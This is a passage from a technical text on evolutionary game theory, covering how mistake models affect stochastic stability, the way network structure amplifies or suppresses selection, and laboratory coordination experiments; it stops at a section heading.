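Mistake counting assumes that players err equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman proved that without this assumption, the method can no longer choose between equilibria.

Their theorem allows each state of the population to have its own mistake rate. It requires that mistakes can eventually take the population from any state to any other, that transition probabilities change smoothly as the mistake rates go to zero, and that the rate in one state affects only the moves out of that state. Under these conditions, any long-run distribution that is possible without mistakes can be approximated arbitrarily closely by the long-run distribution with mistakes, using suitably chosen, arbitrarily small mistake rates. In a coordination game, the distribution being approximated can be all-A, all-B or any split of the time between them.

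Suppose that players in the running game with ten players err at rate ε when A is the best response and at the lower rate ε^α when B is. The probability of leaving all-A is still about 45ε⁸, but the probability of leaving all-B is now about 120ε^(3α). If α is above 8/3, leaving all-B becomes the rarer event as ε shrinks, and all-B is the only stochastically stable state. With α = 3, the population spends 87 per cent of its time near all-B when ε = 5 per cent, and 97 per cent when ε = 1 per cent. If the lower rate is instead kε^(8/3), both exponents are 8, and the ratio of time near all-B to time near all-A tends to 3/(8k³), so a suitable k can produce any split between the two.

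The general proof, which covers any number of states, uses a fixed-point theorem to show that the long-run distributions leave no gaps as the mistake rates range over all possible proportions.

The reversal requires the mistake rate in one equilibrium to fall to zero faster than the rate in the other. In Weidenholzer's example, 101 players need 40 mistakes to leave one equilibrium and 60 to leave the other. Squaring the mistake rate in the first makes its 40 mistakes as unlikely as 80 ordinary ones, which reverses the prediction. The survey describes this as making mistakes "twice as often" in the other equilibrium, but only doubling the rate there would not change the prediction in the limit.

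At a realistic error rate, however, a constant factor can make the limit misleading. If players in the running game err 1,000 times less often near all-B than near all-A, the limit still selects all-A. But when the error rate near all-A is 5 per cent, the population spends 99 per cent of its time near all-B. The limit becomes a good guide only when the rate near all-A falls to about 1 per cent or below.

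Whether the required difference is plausible depends on the game. If mistakes are really experiments, people should experiment less when they are doing well. In the running game this favors A, since players earn 6 at all-A and only 2 at all-B, and only an unusual population would reverse the prediction. In the game of High and Safe, the same tendency works against the prediction of all-Safe. Bergin and Lipman ask why anyone would experiment at all-High, where everybody earns the highest payoff in the game. If the mistake rate at all-High is ε^α, with α above 3/2, a large population ends up there instead of at all-Safe.

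Local interaction also offers some protection here. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi, whose argument Weidenholzer reviews, point out that when the risk-dominant equilibrium spreads between neighbours, the number of mistakes needed to reach it stays fixed as the population grows, while the number needed to leave it increases. In the circle of 100, the probability of a mistake near all-B would have to fall to about ε⁵⁰ before all-B could become the long-run equilibrium.

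An analyst can also manipulate the result by adding a strategy that no sensible player would use, a criticism Weidenholzer credits to Kim and Wong. In the running example with ten players, add a strategy C that always earns −200 and gives A-players −100 and B-players 0 when they meet it. C is worse than A and B against every opponent. But if a single player in all-A chooses C by mistake, A-players earn 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 100 = −4.6, while B would earn 2.7, so everyone switches to B. Moving from all-A to all-B now takes one mistake instead of eight, and all-B becomes stochastically stable. An analyst who leaves out absurd strategies is therefore also making an assumption about mistakes.

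### Mistakes that depend on their cost

The usual reply to Bergin and Lipman is that mistake rates should be derived from the game rather than chosen by the modeller. If players err less when an error would lower their payoff more, the rates still differ from state to state, but the payoffs determine those differences.

Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, compares the unlikelihood of a mistake that lowers a player's payoff by π in three models of this kind. Under uniform mistakes, every mistake is equally unlikely, regardless of π. Under the logit rule, a mistake has a probability of roughly e^(−βπ), so its unlikelihood is proportional to π. The probit rule assumes normally distributed errors in how players perceive payoffs, which makes the unlikelihood proportional to π².

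The difficulty of leaving an equilibrium is the sum of the unlikelihoods of the mistakes needed to reach the barrier. Under the logit rule, a mistake's unlikelihood is the payoff the player loses by making it. In the running game, a player who chooses A when its share is x loses 1 − 4x. In a large population, the sum per player for leaving the state where nobody plays A is therefore the area under this line from x = 0 to x = 1/4, which is 1/8. To leave all-A, the share must fall from 1 to 1/4. The loss from each mistake is then 4x − 1, and the area is 9/8.

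| Kind of mistake | Leaving all-B | Leaving all-A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Logit | 1/8 | 9/8 | 9 |
| Probit | 1/24 | 9/8 | 27 |

Making the probability of a mistake depend on the payoff it loses strengthens the case for A. The same happens in every game with two strategies and payoffs that change linearly with the shares. The loss from a mistake rises at the same rate on both sides of the barrier, so mistakes lose more at the equilibrium with the larger basin. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, reports Blume's general result that the standard predictions still hold for a large class of mistakes that satisfy a symmetry condition. Norman also lists van Damme and Weibull's model, in which players can make mistakes rarer through effort, among those that confirm the risk-dominant equilibrium.

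Counting mistakes is no longer enough in these models, because the most probable path may be gradual. Each step has a resistance, which measures how unlikely it is when mistakes are rare. If one player revises at a time under the logit rule, the three mistakes that take ten players out of all-B have resistances of 1, 0.6 and 0.2, for a total of 1.8, compared with 3 if all three happen at once. Norman shows how to find the most probable path in general by treating the negative logarithm of each transition probability as a distance and running Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network.

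The reply depends on which payoff determines how often players make mistakes. In Blume's model, players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more, while in Bergin and Lipman's they experiment less when they are already doing well. In the game of High and Safe, a mistake loses a player 4 at all-High and 6 at all-Safe, so Blume's assumption makes all-Safe more stable. But players earn more at all-High, so Bergin and Lipman's assumption makes all-High more stable. In Lim and Neary's experiment, deviations depended on the payoff from the best response and not on the payoff from deviating, which fits Bergin and Lipman's assumption better.

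Even so, the prediction may still hold. Suppose the probability of a mistake is e^(−β × payoff), where the payoff is what the best response currently earns. The resistance to leaving is then 2.56 per head for all-High and 3.24 for all-Safe, so all-Safe is still the predicted long-run equilibrium. The result would reverse only if higher payoffs reduced mistakes more sharply than this. That could happen in another of Blume's models, which Bergin and Lipman describe. The mistake rate in a state falls quickly with the number of times the population has visited it, so an equilibrium that the population happens to visit often in the early periods can become very hard to leave.

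With more than two strategies, the choice between reasonable models of mistakes can determine the outcome. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, studies two populations, such as workers and employers, who must agree on how to divide a gain. A pair that names the same contract gets the agreed payoffs, and any other pair gets nothing. Mistakes can be uniform or logit. They can also be unintentional, going in any direction, or intentional, with players who deviate only asking for more. Each of the four combinations leads to a different formula for the long-run contract.

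Suppose a worker can get at most 100 and an employer at most 200, and that if the worker gets t, the employer gets 200 × (1 − (t/100)²). The four formulas then give:

| Mistakes | Long-run contract | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, unintentional | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 62 | 124 |
| Uniform, intentional | Nash solution | 58 | 133 |
| Logit, unintentional | Logit solution | 66 | 112 |
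| Logit, intentional | Egalitarian solution | 78 | 78 |

Across the rows, the worker's payoff varies by a third and the employer's by more than two fifths, although the game and the best responses stay the same. The cost-based reply therefore works well for two-strategy games but much less well for bargaining, where a prediction can be no more reliable than the evidence on how people deviate.

### Imitating lucky players

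Best response tends to favour the risk-dominant strategy because, when everyone plays Safe, a player gains by switching to High only if most others switch too. Weidenholzer reports that Robson and Vega-Redondo found, in a 1996 model with random matching, that imitation leads to the efficient equilibrium instead.

An example with 100 players in the game of High and Safe shows how this can happen. In each period, the players form random pairs, play once and then all copy the strategy that earned the higher average payoff. At all-Safe, everyone earns 6. If two players choose High by mistake and are paired with each other, they earn 8, and everyone copies them. The chance that they are paired is 1 in 99, however rare mistakes are. Leaving all-High takes at least 34 mistakes, because with fewer than that, most High players still meet each other and earn 8. All-High, the efficient equilibrium,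 is therefore the long-run equilibrium when mistakes are rare, and the number of mistakes needed to reach it does not grow with the population.

The efficient strategy benefits when players copy results from a few actual encounters, in which a small group can be lucky. Imitation alone does not give it this advantage. Kandori and colleagues' rule is also imitative, as Weidenholzer notes, since players switch to the strategy with the higher average payoff. But in their model every player's payoff is an average over the whole population, so two High players cannot do well just by meeting each other. Pairwise comparison with rare mutation also uses averages, and also favours Safe. Anyone applying these models should therefore find out whether people see average results or individual successes.

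### What to report

A claim that an equilibrium is stochastically stable should come with the rule by which players adjust, the information they have, the pattern of who meets whom and the full list of strategies. It also helps to report how many mistakes it takes to leave each equilibrium, because a small difference makes the result less reliable. In the running example with ten players, the numbers are 3 and 8, which is a wide margin. If they were 40 and 41, the analysis would not be a strong reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

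The report should then give the expected waiting time at a realistic error rate and compare it with the period of interest. If the wait is much longer than that period, the starting state is a better forecast than the long-run equilibrium. In the running game with a 5 per cent error rate and uniform mistakes, the forecast for ten players is all-A after a few hundred periods. For 100 players who all meet each other, the forecast is whichever equilibrium the population starts in.

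It is also better to compute the long-run shares at that error rate than to rely only on the limit. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, generalise stochastic stability by looking for the outcome with the largest long-run probability under a given model of mistakes. With two strategies and the uniform model, the calculation needs only two binomial probabilities.

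Finally, the analyst should repeat the calculation with uniform and cost-dependent mistakes, and state how unequal the mistake rates would have to be to change the answer. For ten players in the running game, the mistake rate near all-B would have to be below ε^(8/3), where ε is the rate near all-A. If ε is 5 per cent, that threshold is about 0.03 per cent, roughly 150 times lower. A reader who knows the population can judge whether such a large difference is likely.

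## Adding population structure: networks that strengthen or weaken selection

In the previous section, players reached a new equilibrium sooner when they were placed on a circle. In the other models so far, any individual could replace any other. But cells in a tissue mostly displace their neighbours, and people mostly copy those they know. In 2005, Erez Lieberman, Christoph Hauert and Martin Nowak proposed evolutionary graph theory, a general model of such populations.

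Each individual occupies one node of a network, or graph. If two nodes are linked, an offspring of the individual at either one can replace the individual at the other. A node's degree is its number of links. The original model uses birth–death updating, in which an individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. If every node is linked to every other, the model is essentially the Moran process.

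### Networks that change nothing

Many networks have no effect on the fixation probability. Let w_ij be the probability that an offspring born at node i lands on node j. A node's temperature is the sum of these probabilities over all links into it, so the occupant of a hot node is replaced often. If all nodes have the same temperature, a mutant with constant relative fitness r has the same fixation probability as in a well-mixed population. This result, called the isothermal theorem, applies to every network in which all nodes have the same degree and all links are equally strong, such as a ring.

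The proof compares traffic in two directions. Every offspring lands somewhere, so the weights out of each node add up to 1. If all temperatures are equal, the weights into each node also add up to 1. Now take any group of m mutants. The weights leaving their nodes add up to m, and so do the weights arriving there. Links between two mutants count equally in both totals, so the weight W from mutants to residents must equal the weight from residents to mutants. If F is the total fitness of the population,

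chance of gaining a mutant = rW/F

chance of losing a mutant = W/F.

The ratio γ is therefore 1/r wherever the mutants are, so the exact formula again gives (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In *Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process*, Svoboda, Joshi and colleagues (2024) describe this as a random walk with a constant forward bias.

W does affect how often the number of mutants changes. With 50 mutants side by side on a ring of 100, W is 1, compared with about 25 in a well-mixed population, so the number changes about 25 times less often. The proof also requires constant fitness. In a game, payoffs depend on who the neighbours are, so even a ring can change the outcome.

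### The star amplifies selection

A star has a central node, the hub, linked to every other node. These other nodes, the leaves, are linked only to the hub. Suppose j of the n leaves hold mutants. In a large star, leaves produce nearly all the offspring, and each of these replaces the individual at the hub. The hub therefore holds a mutant with probability about jr/(jr + n − j).

A leaf changes only when the hub's occupant reproduces, and a mutant there does so r times as often as a resident. The chance of gaining a mutant leaf is thus proportional to jr × r × (n − j), and the chance of losing one to (n − j) × 1 × j. Their ratio is r². Fitness counts twice, once on the way into the hub and once on the way out, and replacing r by r² in the usual formula gives

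ρ ≈ (1 − 1/r²)/(1 − 1/r^(2N)).

For r = 1.1 and a large population, ρ rises from about 0.091 in a well-mixed population to about 0.174 on a star. The approximation is less accurate for smaller stars. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists exact formulas, which give 0.170 for 100 individuals. For ten individuals, the exact value is 0.182, compared with 0.204 from the approximation and 0.148 in a well-mixed population.

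The same doubling works against harmful mutants. A mutant that is 1 per cent less fit than the residents has a fixation probability of 0.0058 in a well-mixed population of 100 and 0.0032 on a star. A network is an amplifier of selection if it makes beneficial mutants more likely to fix and harmful ones less likely, and a suppressor if it does the reverse.

### One source node suppresses it

The simplest suppressor is a line in which each individual's offspring can replace only the next individual along. Nobody can replace the first, so its descendants eventually fill the whole line. A mutant takes over only if it arises in the first position, which has probability 1/N whatever its fitness. With 100 individuals, a mutant with r = 1.1 has a fixation probability of 0.01, compared with 0.091 in a well-mixed population. A mutant half as fit as the residents also has a fixation probability of 0.01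 on the line.

Suppression is weaker when a small group supplies everyone else. Suppose ten well-mixed individuals send offspring to 90 others but receive none back. To take over, a mutant must arise among the ten, which has probability 0.1, and then spread through all ten, which has probability 0.148 for r = 1.1. Its fixation probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.148 = 0.0148. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, mention hierarchical tissues as an example. If two separate nodes have no incoming links, no mutant can take over the population, because its descendants can't occupy both nodes.

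### The order of birth and death matters

Under death–birth updating, a random individual dies first, and its neighbours then compete for the empty node in proportion to their fitness. In a well-mixed population this hardly alters the fixation probability, but on a star it reverses the result. For 100 individuals, with mutants starting at random nodes, the exact formulas give:

| | r = 0.99 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
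|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, birth–death | 0.0058 | 0.01 | 0.091 |
| Star, birth–death | 0.0032 | 0.01 | 0.170 |
| Well-mixed, death–birth | 0.0059 | 0.01 | 0.090 |
| Star, death–birth | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.011 |

In 99 of every 100 steps, a leaf of the star dies, and the hub's offspring fills the gap without competition because the hub is the leaf's only neighbour. Fitness matters only when the hub dies, and by then its offspring have replaced about half of the leaves. A neutral mutant that starts in the hub takes over with probability 0.5 under death–birth updating, compared with about 0.0001 under birth–death updating. In a large star, the fixation probability of a randomly placed mutant is only about r/N.

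Hindersin and Traulsen tested whether the star is typical. They generated random networks of up to 14 nodes by linking each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. They then calculated fixation probabilities for r = 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 by solving linear equations for up to 2^N states, where N is the number of nodes. Nearly all the networks with unequal temperatures were amplifiers under birth–death updating, but under death–birth updating nearly all were suppressors and none were amplifiers. Suppressors also became common under birth–death updating when links ran in only one direction.

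Alcalde Cuesta and others supported the first result by examining all 11,117 networks with eight nodes, 95 per cent of which were amplifiers under birth–death updating (cited in Dew and Overton, 2025, *Understanding the rift between update rules in Evolutionary Graph Theory*). About 4 per cent switched between amplifying and suppressing as the mutant's fitness changed. Herrerías-Azcué, Pérez-Muñuzuri and Galla (2019), in *Motion, fixation probability and the choice of an evolutionary process*, caution that Hindersin and Traulsen's finding covers only small networks and only selection on reproduction. The effects can also be small, because large random networks behave almost like well-mixed populations under birth–death updating.

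Even the isothermal theorem depends on the update rule. On a ring of 100 under death–birth updating, a mutant with r = 1.1 has a fixation probability of 0.087, slightly below the well-mixed 0.090. Allen, Sample and colleagues (2020), in *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating*, prove that the theorem still holds under this rule to first order in the mutant's advantage. Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015), in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes*, show that it holds fully under death–birth updating if mutants differ from residents in death rate rather than reproduction rate.

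### Between the two rules

Real populations probably follow neither rule exactly. Dew and Overton therefore use a model in which births and deaths are separate events. A newborn can displace a neighbour, as in birth–death updating, or an individual can die naturally and leave a gap for its neighbours to fill, as in death–birth updating. Without natural deaths, the star is an amplifier. Their result for a very large star, in which offspring may also replace their own parent, amounts to

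ρ ≈ (r − 1)/(r + 4δ),

where δ is the natural death rate and residents give birth at rate 1. With r = 1.1 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.067, below the well-mixed 0.091. Natural deaths let the hub's occupant place several offspring on leaves before another individual replaces it, and those gains depend on luck instead of fitness.

A star switches from amplifier to suppressor at a natural death rate on the order of 1/√N, so larger stars lose their amplification at lower death rates. For 10,000 individuals, the threshold is about 0.01. In simulations with 4 to 50 nodes and r = 3, Dew and Overton found that the threshold was always below 1/√N.

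Brewster and colleagues mix the two rules by making each step death–birth with probability δ and birth–death otherwise. On a very large star, a branching-process calculation like Haldane's gives ρ ≈ 1 − 1/(1 + (1 − δ)(r − 1)) for any fixed δ above zero. With δ = 0.5 and r = 1.1, ρ is 0.048, about half the well-mixed value. They also cite *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating* (Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2020), which shows that with any share of death–birth steps, a network can amplify selection only over a limited range of r.

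Mixing birth–death and death–birth updating can produce a fixation probability outside the range of the two separate rules. In *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a five-node network on which a neutral mutant at one particular node fixes with probability 0.194 under birth–death updating, 0.167 under death–birth updating and 0.2 when the two are equally likely. They prove that equal mixing gives a neutral mutant a fixation probability of exactly 1/N from every node of every network.

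Svoboda and colleagues found networks that amplify selection under both pure rules when the mutant's fitness advantage is at most 20 per cent. The star is not one of them, so calling a real population an amplifier because it looks like a star would require evidence that its members rarely die except when a newborn displaces them.

### What strong amplifiers cost

More elaborate networks can amplify selection more strongly than the star. In a superstar, which EvoLudo's *Evolutionary dynamics* illustrates, the hub sends offspring to several groups of nodes, and each group sends its own offspring back through a one-way chain. Longer chains give stronger amplification. The original claim was that an advantage r acts like r^k, where k grows with the length of the chain, so the chance of losing a beneficial mutant in a large network is r^(−k). In *On the fixation probability of superstars*, Díaz,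 Goldberg and colleagues (2012) proved that this formula is wrong for k = 5, where the chance of loss falls no faster than about r^(−4). They still believe the qualitative claim that superstars amplify selection strongly.

Amplification usually slows fixation. The hub of a star with 100 nodes reproduces about once per generation, so only about one leaf can change per generation. A neutral mutant takes 99 generations to take over a well-mixed population, but nearly 10,000 on the star. According to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*, the average fixation time goes to infinity as amplification increases. When time is limited, a faster process may be more useful than a higher eventual chance of fixation.

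The results so far also assume that mutants are equally likely to appear at any node. If mutations happen during reproduction, mutants appear where offspring land. On a star of 100 nodes, that is the hub 99 per cent of the time. A leaf's offspring then usually replaces the mutant before the mutant can reproduce. With r = 1.1, the fixation probability falls from 0.170 to 0.0036, far below the 0.091 for a well-mixed population.

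Special link weights can restore the advantage. Suppose that in a star of 10,000, 90 per cent of offspring born on a leaf replace their own parent and the rest go to the hub. About 90 per cent of mutants then arise on leaves. Offspring from the leaves still replace the hub's occupant about 1,000 times for each time the hub reproduces, so a mutant's relative fitness r still acts as about r². For r = 1.1 the fixation probability is about 0.9 × 0.174 = 0.156. A designer could build such a network, but there is little reason to expect one to arise by chance.

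### Fewer takeovers can mean a fitter population

When mutants arise during birth–death reproduction, the star lowers the fixation probability of beneficial and harmful mutants alike. Sharma, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution*, call such a structure a suppressor of fixation. Average fitness over a long period depends on how often beneficial mutants take over relative to harmful ones, so a suppressor of fixation doesn't necessarily hinder adaptation.

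Suppose two variants mutate into each other equally often, and one is 1 per cent fitter. In a population of 100 with very rare mutation, the time shares follow from the two fixation probabilities:

| | Fitter variant takes over | Less fit variant takes over | Time spent with the fitter variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0.0157 | 0.0059 | 73% |
| Star, mutants arising at birth | 0.00046 | 0.000066 | 87% |

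The star makes beneficial takeovers 34 times rarer and harmful ones 89 times rarer. The population therefore improves less often, but its long-run average fitness is higher because the star reduces harmful takeovers more than beneficial ones.

The star's benefit takes a long time to appear. A well-mixed population that starts with the less fit variant needs about 64 beneficial mutants before one takes over, while the star needs about 2,200. If the environment changes often, the well-mixed population will usually be better adapted.

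### Cooperation among neighbours

Structure can also decide whether cooperation spreads. Suppose a cooperator pays a cost c for each neighbour to receive a benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. In a well-mixed population, defectors always earn more. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation under death–birth updating if

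b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours. A lone cooperator's fixation probability is then above 1/N, and a lone defector's is below it.

The derivation assumes weak selection, the same degree k at every node and a population much larger than k. It uses pair approximation, which tracks how often each pair of types occurs at neighbouring nodes but ignores larger patterns. Let q_CC be the probability that a neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and q_CD the probability that a neighbour of a defector is a cooperator.

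When a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, the parent is one cooperating neighbour, and the other k − 1 neighbours include (k − 1)q_CD cooperators on average. The number of neighbouring pairs of cooperators therefore rises by 1 + (k − 1)q_CD. When a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, the number falls by (k − 1)q_CC. Under weak selection, both replacements are about equally frequent, and the local pattern settles down long before the overall share of cooperators changes much. The gains and losses then balance:

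(k − 1)q_CC − (k − 1)q_CD = 1.

Suppose an individual dies, and a neighbouring cooperator and defector compete to fill the gap. The individual who died affected both payoffs equally, so only each competitor's other k − 1 neighbours matter. The cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them, which is worth b, but cooperating lowers its payoff by ck. It therefore has the higher payoff if b > ck, so with four neighbours the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

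Under birth–death updating, cooperation never gains from this clustering, because an adjacent cooperator and defector compete to reproduce next. The cooperator has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, while only the cooperator loses fitness by helping.

If people instead keep their own strategy or imitate a neighbour, with probabilities proportional to fitness, the condition is b/c > k + 2. For mixed updating, Brewster and colleagues report a 2013 result by Zukewich and others, b/c > k/δ, where δ is the fraction of steps that are death–birth. With four neighbours and half of the steps death–birth, the benefit must exceed eight times the cost. Claiming that a network promotes cooperation therefore requires evidence for how people update their strategies as well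 as for who is connected to whom.

Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the rule with simulations of 100 and 500 individuals on rings, grids and several kinds of random network, using a million runs for each fixation probability. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary but not always sufficient. The rule was least accurate for 100 individuals with an average of ten neighbours each, especially where some had many more links than others. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an effective degree for networks where links differ in strength but every node has the same total link strength. This takes the strength of each link into account, so someone with 100 acquaintances and three close friends may count as having only a few neighbours.

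The same method covers coordination games. Under birth–death updating, Ohtsuki and colleagues' inequality changes the one-third law to x* < (k + 1)/(3k), so the invasion barrier x* must be below 5/12 with four neighbours and below 1/2 on a ring. The game used as our running example has a barrier of 1/4, which meets this condition for any k.

Death–birth updating can help an efficient strategy even more. On a ring, it favours the fixation of A if 3a + b > c + 3d. In the previous section's game of High and Safe, the condition becomes 24 > 22, so selection favours the fixation of a lone High player even though the barrier is 60 per cent. If each individual has three or more neighbours, the corresponding condition fails.

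### Bacteria in connected patches

In laboratory tests, each node holds a whole population instead of a single individual. For *Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations* (2023), Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in groups of four patches. They introduced a rare antibiotic-resistant mutant, with a fitness advantage of about 20 per cent, into one outer patch. Each day they moved some bacteria between patches, either through a central hub or evenly among all four, and measured how common the mutant had become.

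At migration rates of 20 and 30 per cent, the mutant spread faster with even mixing. At 1 and 10 per cent there was no clear difference, and at 0.01 per cent and below it spread somewhat faster on the star for a few days. With slow migration, the mutant first became common in its own patch and then reached the hub repeatedly, so chance was less likely to eliminate it there. When the researchers varied the direction of migration, the mutant spread faster on the star only if migration was slow and more bacteria moved into the hub than out. A stricter daily bottleneck, which strengthens drift, made this difference larger and longer-lasting.

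In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Chakraborty, Kassen and Desai (2026) let mutations arise naturally for about 100 generations in 64 such groups. Among groups with small populations, those arranged in a star adapted up to 1.5 times as fast as evenly mixed ones. The evidence was clear for final population density (p < 0.01) and weaker for growth rate (p = 0.06). In large populations, where many beneficial mutations compete at once, the layout made no detectable difference. Star groups with small populations also acquired mutations in the same genes more often, as expected if chance eliminated fewer of the most useful mutations.

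These experiments are good evidence that structure can change the speed of adaptation, but they do not confirm the r² rule. They measured the spread of mutants and gains in fitness, not the fixation probability of a single mutant. Even the small patches had effective sizes of around 100,000. In the 2026 experiment, three times as many bacteria moved into the hub as out of it, so the result may depend on this imbalance as well as the star layout. The observed speed is also hard to reconcile with the individual-based model, in which a star makes fixation more likely but slower.

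## Comparing predictions with laboratory experiments

Laboratory games with people can test assumptions about how individuals choose strategies, which experiments with bacteria cannot do because bacteria do not choose. The researcher sets the payoffs, decides who meets whom and records every choice. The researcher can then check the update rule, the pattern of mistakes and the equilibrium that a group reaches within an hour or two.

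These experiments are too short to test long-run predictions. With uniform mistakes at a rate of 5 per cent, 20 players of the running game would need about 3,000 rounds on average to leave all-B, and the longest experiments last 200 rounds. Most experiments on people also have only three to eight groups per game, whereas Buri followed 107 populations of flies. The thousands of individual choices are therefore stronger evidence than the few group outcomes.

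### How often people play the best response

In coordination games, people usually play the best response to the previous round more than nine times in ten. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found that they did so 96 per cent of the time. Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, used the same experiments to study how the other 4 per cent of choices affect a group.

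In the first experiment, 20 people formed a circle in which each was linked to four others, and they chose red or blue in each of 150 rounds. A player earned one unit for every neighbour with the same colour, plus a bonus for choosing a favourite colour, red for half the players and blue for the rest. Suppose the bonus is one unit and everyone starts with their favourite. Each player then matches two neighbours and earns 3, but would earn only 2 by switching, so without mistakes the circle stays split. But two mistakes close together can make the neighbours switch, then their neighbours, until everyone has the same colour. With a bonus of three units, such mistakes do not spread.

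All three groups with the small bonus soon settled on one colour, and all three with the large bonus stayed split. A model that left out mistakes would therefore have predicted the wrong outcome for every small-bonus group, even though it would have predicted nearly every individual choice correctly.

Mäs and Helbing fitted the logit rule to the choices and estimated β at 1.5, with a standard error of 0.02. This value explains why the small-bonus groups changed so quickly. With the small bonus, a mistake in the split circle loses a player one unit, so the rule predicts that players make mistakes 18 per cent of the time, or three to four per round in a group of 20. With the large bonus, a mistake loses a player three units and the predicted rate is 1 per cent.

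Their second experiment showed a limit of the best-response rule. Each player was now linked only to people with the other favourite colour. If everyone starts with their favourite, nobody matches, so everyone's best response is to switch, and then nobody matches again. With the small bonus, the fitted model predicts that the group will keep switching back and forth for all 150 rounds. But all three groups soon settled on one colour, evidently because people noticed that responding to the last round was not working.

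The high rate of best responses is also partly due to the design. Participants saw their neighbours' colours but not their payoffs, so they could not copy whoever was most successful. They also did not know the shape of the network or the number of rounds. The experiment shows that people play the best response when they have little other information, but it provides little evidence about whether they would imitate success if they could see it.

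### When people deviate

Lim and Neary gave their participants more information. They ran 12 sessions in which 20 people chose between two languages for 200 rounds, and each player's earnings rose with the number of others who chose the same language. The players were divided into a larger and a smaller group, which preferred different languages. They could all settle on either language, or each group could keep its own favourite.

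Players deviated from the best response in 7.6 per cent of decisions, and less often as the session went on. The rate depended heavily on whose favourite the best response was:

| | Larger group, best response is its favourite | Larger group, best response is the other language | Smaller group, best response is its favourite | Smaller group, best response is the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
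| Game 1 | 2% | 16% | 9% | 21% |
| Game 2 | 1% | 79% | 5% | 18% |
| Game 3 | 7% | 13% | 1% | 35% |

Players who had just deviated from the best response did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time for players who had just played it. In exit surveys, some said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current language.

If players had made mistakes independently, the population would have changed equilibrium much less often than it did. In Game 1, a population that has settled on the smaller group's language needs nine deviations to leave it. If all 20 players erred independently at that game's average rate of 10.8 per cent, nine or more would err in the same round about once in 9,400 rounds. Yet even the calmest session crossed between basins of attraction five times in 200 rounds. Some crossings needed only a few deviations,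 because the population was leaving the state in which each group speaks its own language. But that session started near this state and must have returned to it at least twice. Such returns are far more likely when some players stubbornly keep choosing their favourite language.

Mäs and Nax, by contrast, found little evidence that deviations cluster in time. They did find that some people deviate more than others, which could account for part of Lim and Neary's result, because a person who often deviates is more likely than average to have deviated in the previous round.

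The two experiments also seem to disagree about payoffs. Mäs and Nax found that people deviated less often when they lost more by deviating, as the logit rule assumes. Lim and Neary found that only the payoff from the best response mattered, not the payoff from deviating, which fits Bergin and Lipman's assumption better.

Lim and Neary's data, however, barely separate the effects of the two payoffs, because each additional person who speaks a language raises the payoff from choosing it and lowers the payoff from choosing the other. Within one group and for a given best response, the two payoffs therefore move in opposite directions, and only comparisons between groups, games and languages can separate their effects. The effect of the best-response payoff is clear only in Game 3 and in the pooled data. In Game 3, the payoff from deviating also had a statistically significant effect, but in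 the opposite direction to the logit rule's prediction. Both experiments are at least consistent with people deviating less when they have more to lose, and Hwang and colleagues, who include Lim and Neary, cite both as evidence that deviations depend on payoffs.

Differences in design may explain the rest. Mäs and Nax showed participants their payoff for each possible number of matching neighbours, which made the loss from a deviation easy to see. Lim and Neary showed the payoffs from each kind of pairwise meeting and left players to work out the average. Their players also knew the other group's payoffs, so they had more reason to hold out or send signals. But their games had 80 payoff levels, compared with six in half of Mäs and Nax's treatments, which should make a smooth relation between loss and deviation easier to detect.

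When players have only two options, they can deviate in only one way, so it is hard to tell a deliberate deviation from a slip. Hwang and colleagues therefore gave players five possible contracts. In each of five sessions, two populations of ten had to agree on a contract over 200 periods, and nobody knew the other population's payoffs. In 844 of the 1,012 deviations, the player asked for more than the best response would have given. Players in one population whose best response was the middle contract asked for more in 94 per cent of their deviations, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Players also deviated more often when the best response paid less.

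These results favour the model with intentional, cost-dependent mistakes, which predicts equal payoffs in the long run. But only one of the five sessions reached the egalitarian contract, while three reached the Nash contract. This doesn't refute the prediction, because 200 periods may be far too few to show the long-run outcome. Three pilot sessions in which players could see each other's payoffs all reached the egalitarian contract within a few periods. The players probably brought a norm of fairness, which a model of blind adjustment leaves out.

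In *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024) studied two groups that could coordinate only by accepting unequal payoffs, and changed the size of the payoff gap after 50 periods. Widening the gap destabilised the convention, and a sudden increase did so more than a gradual one. Here too, members of the disadvantaged group were the first to deviate.

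### Which equilibrium groups reach

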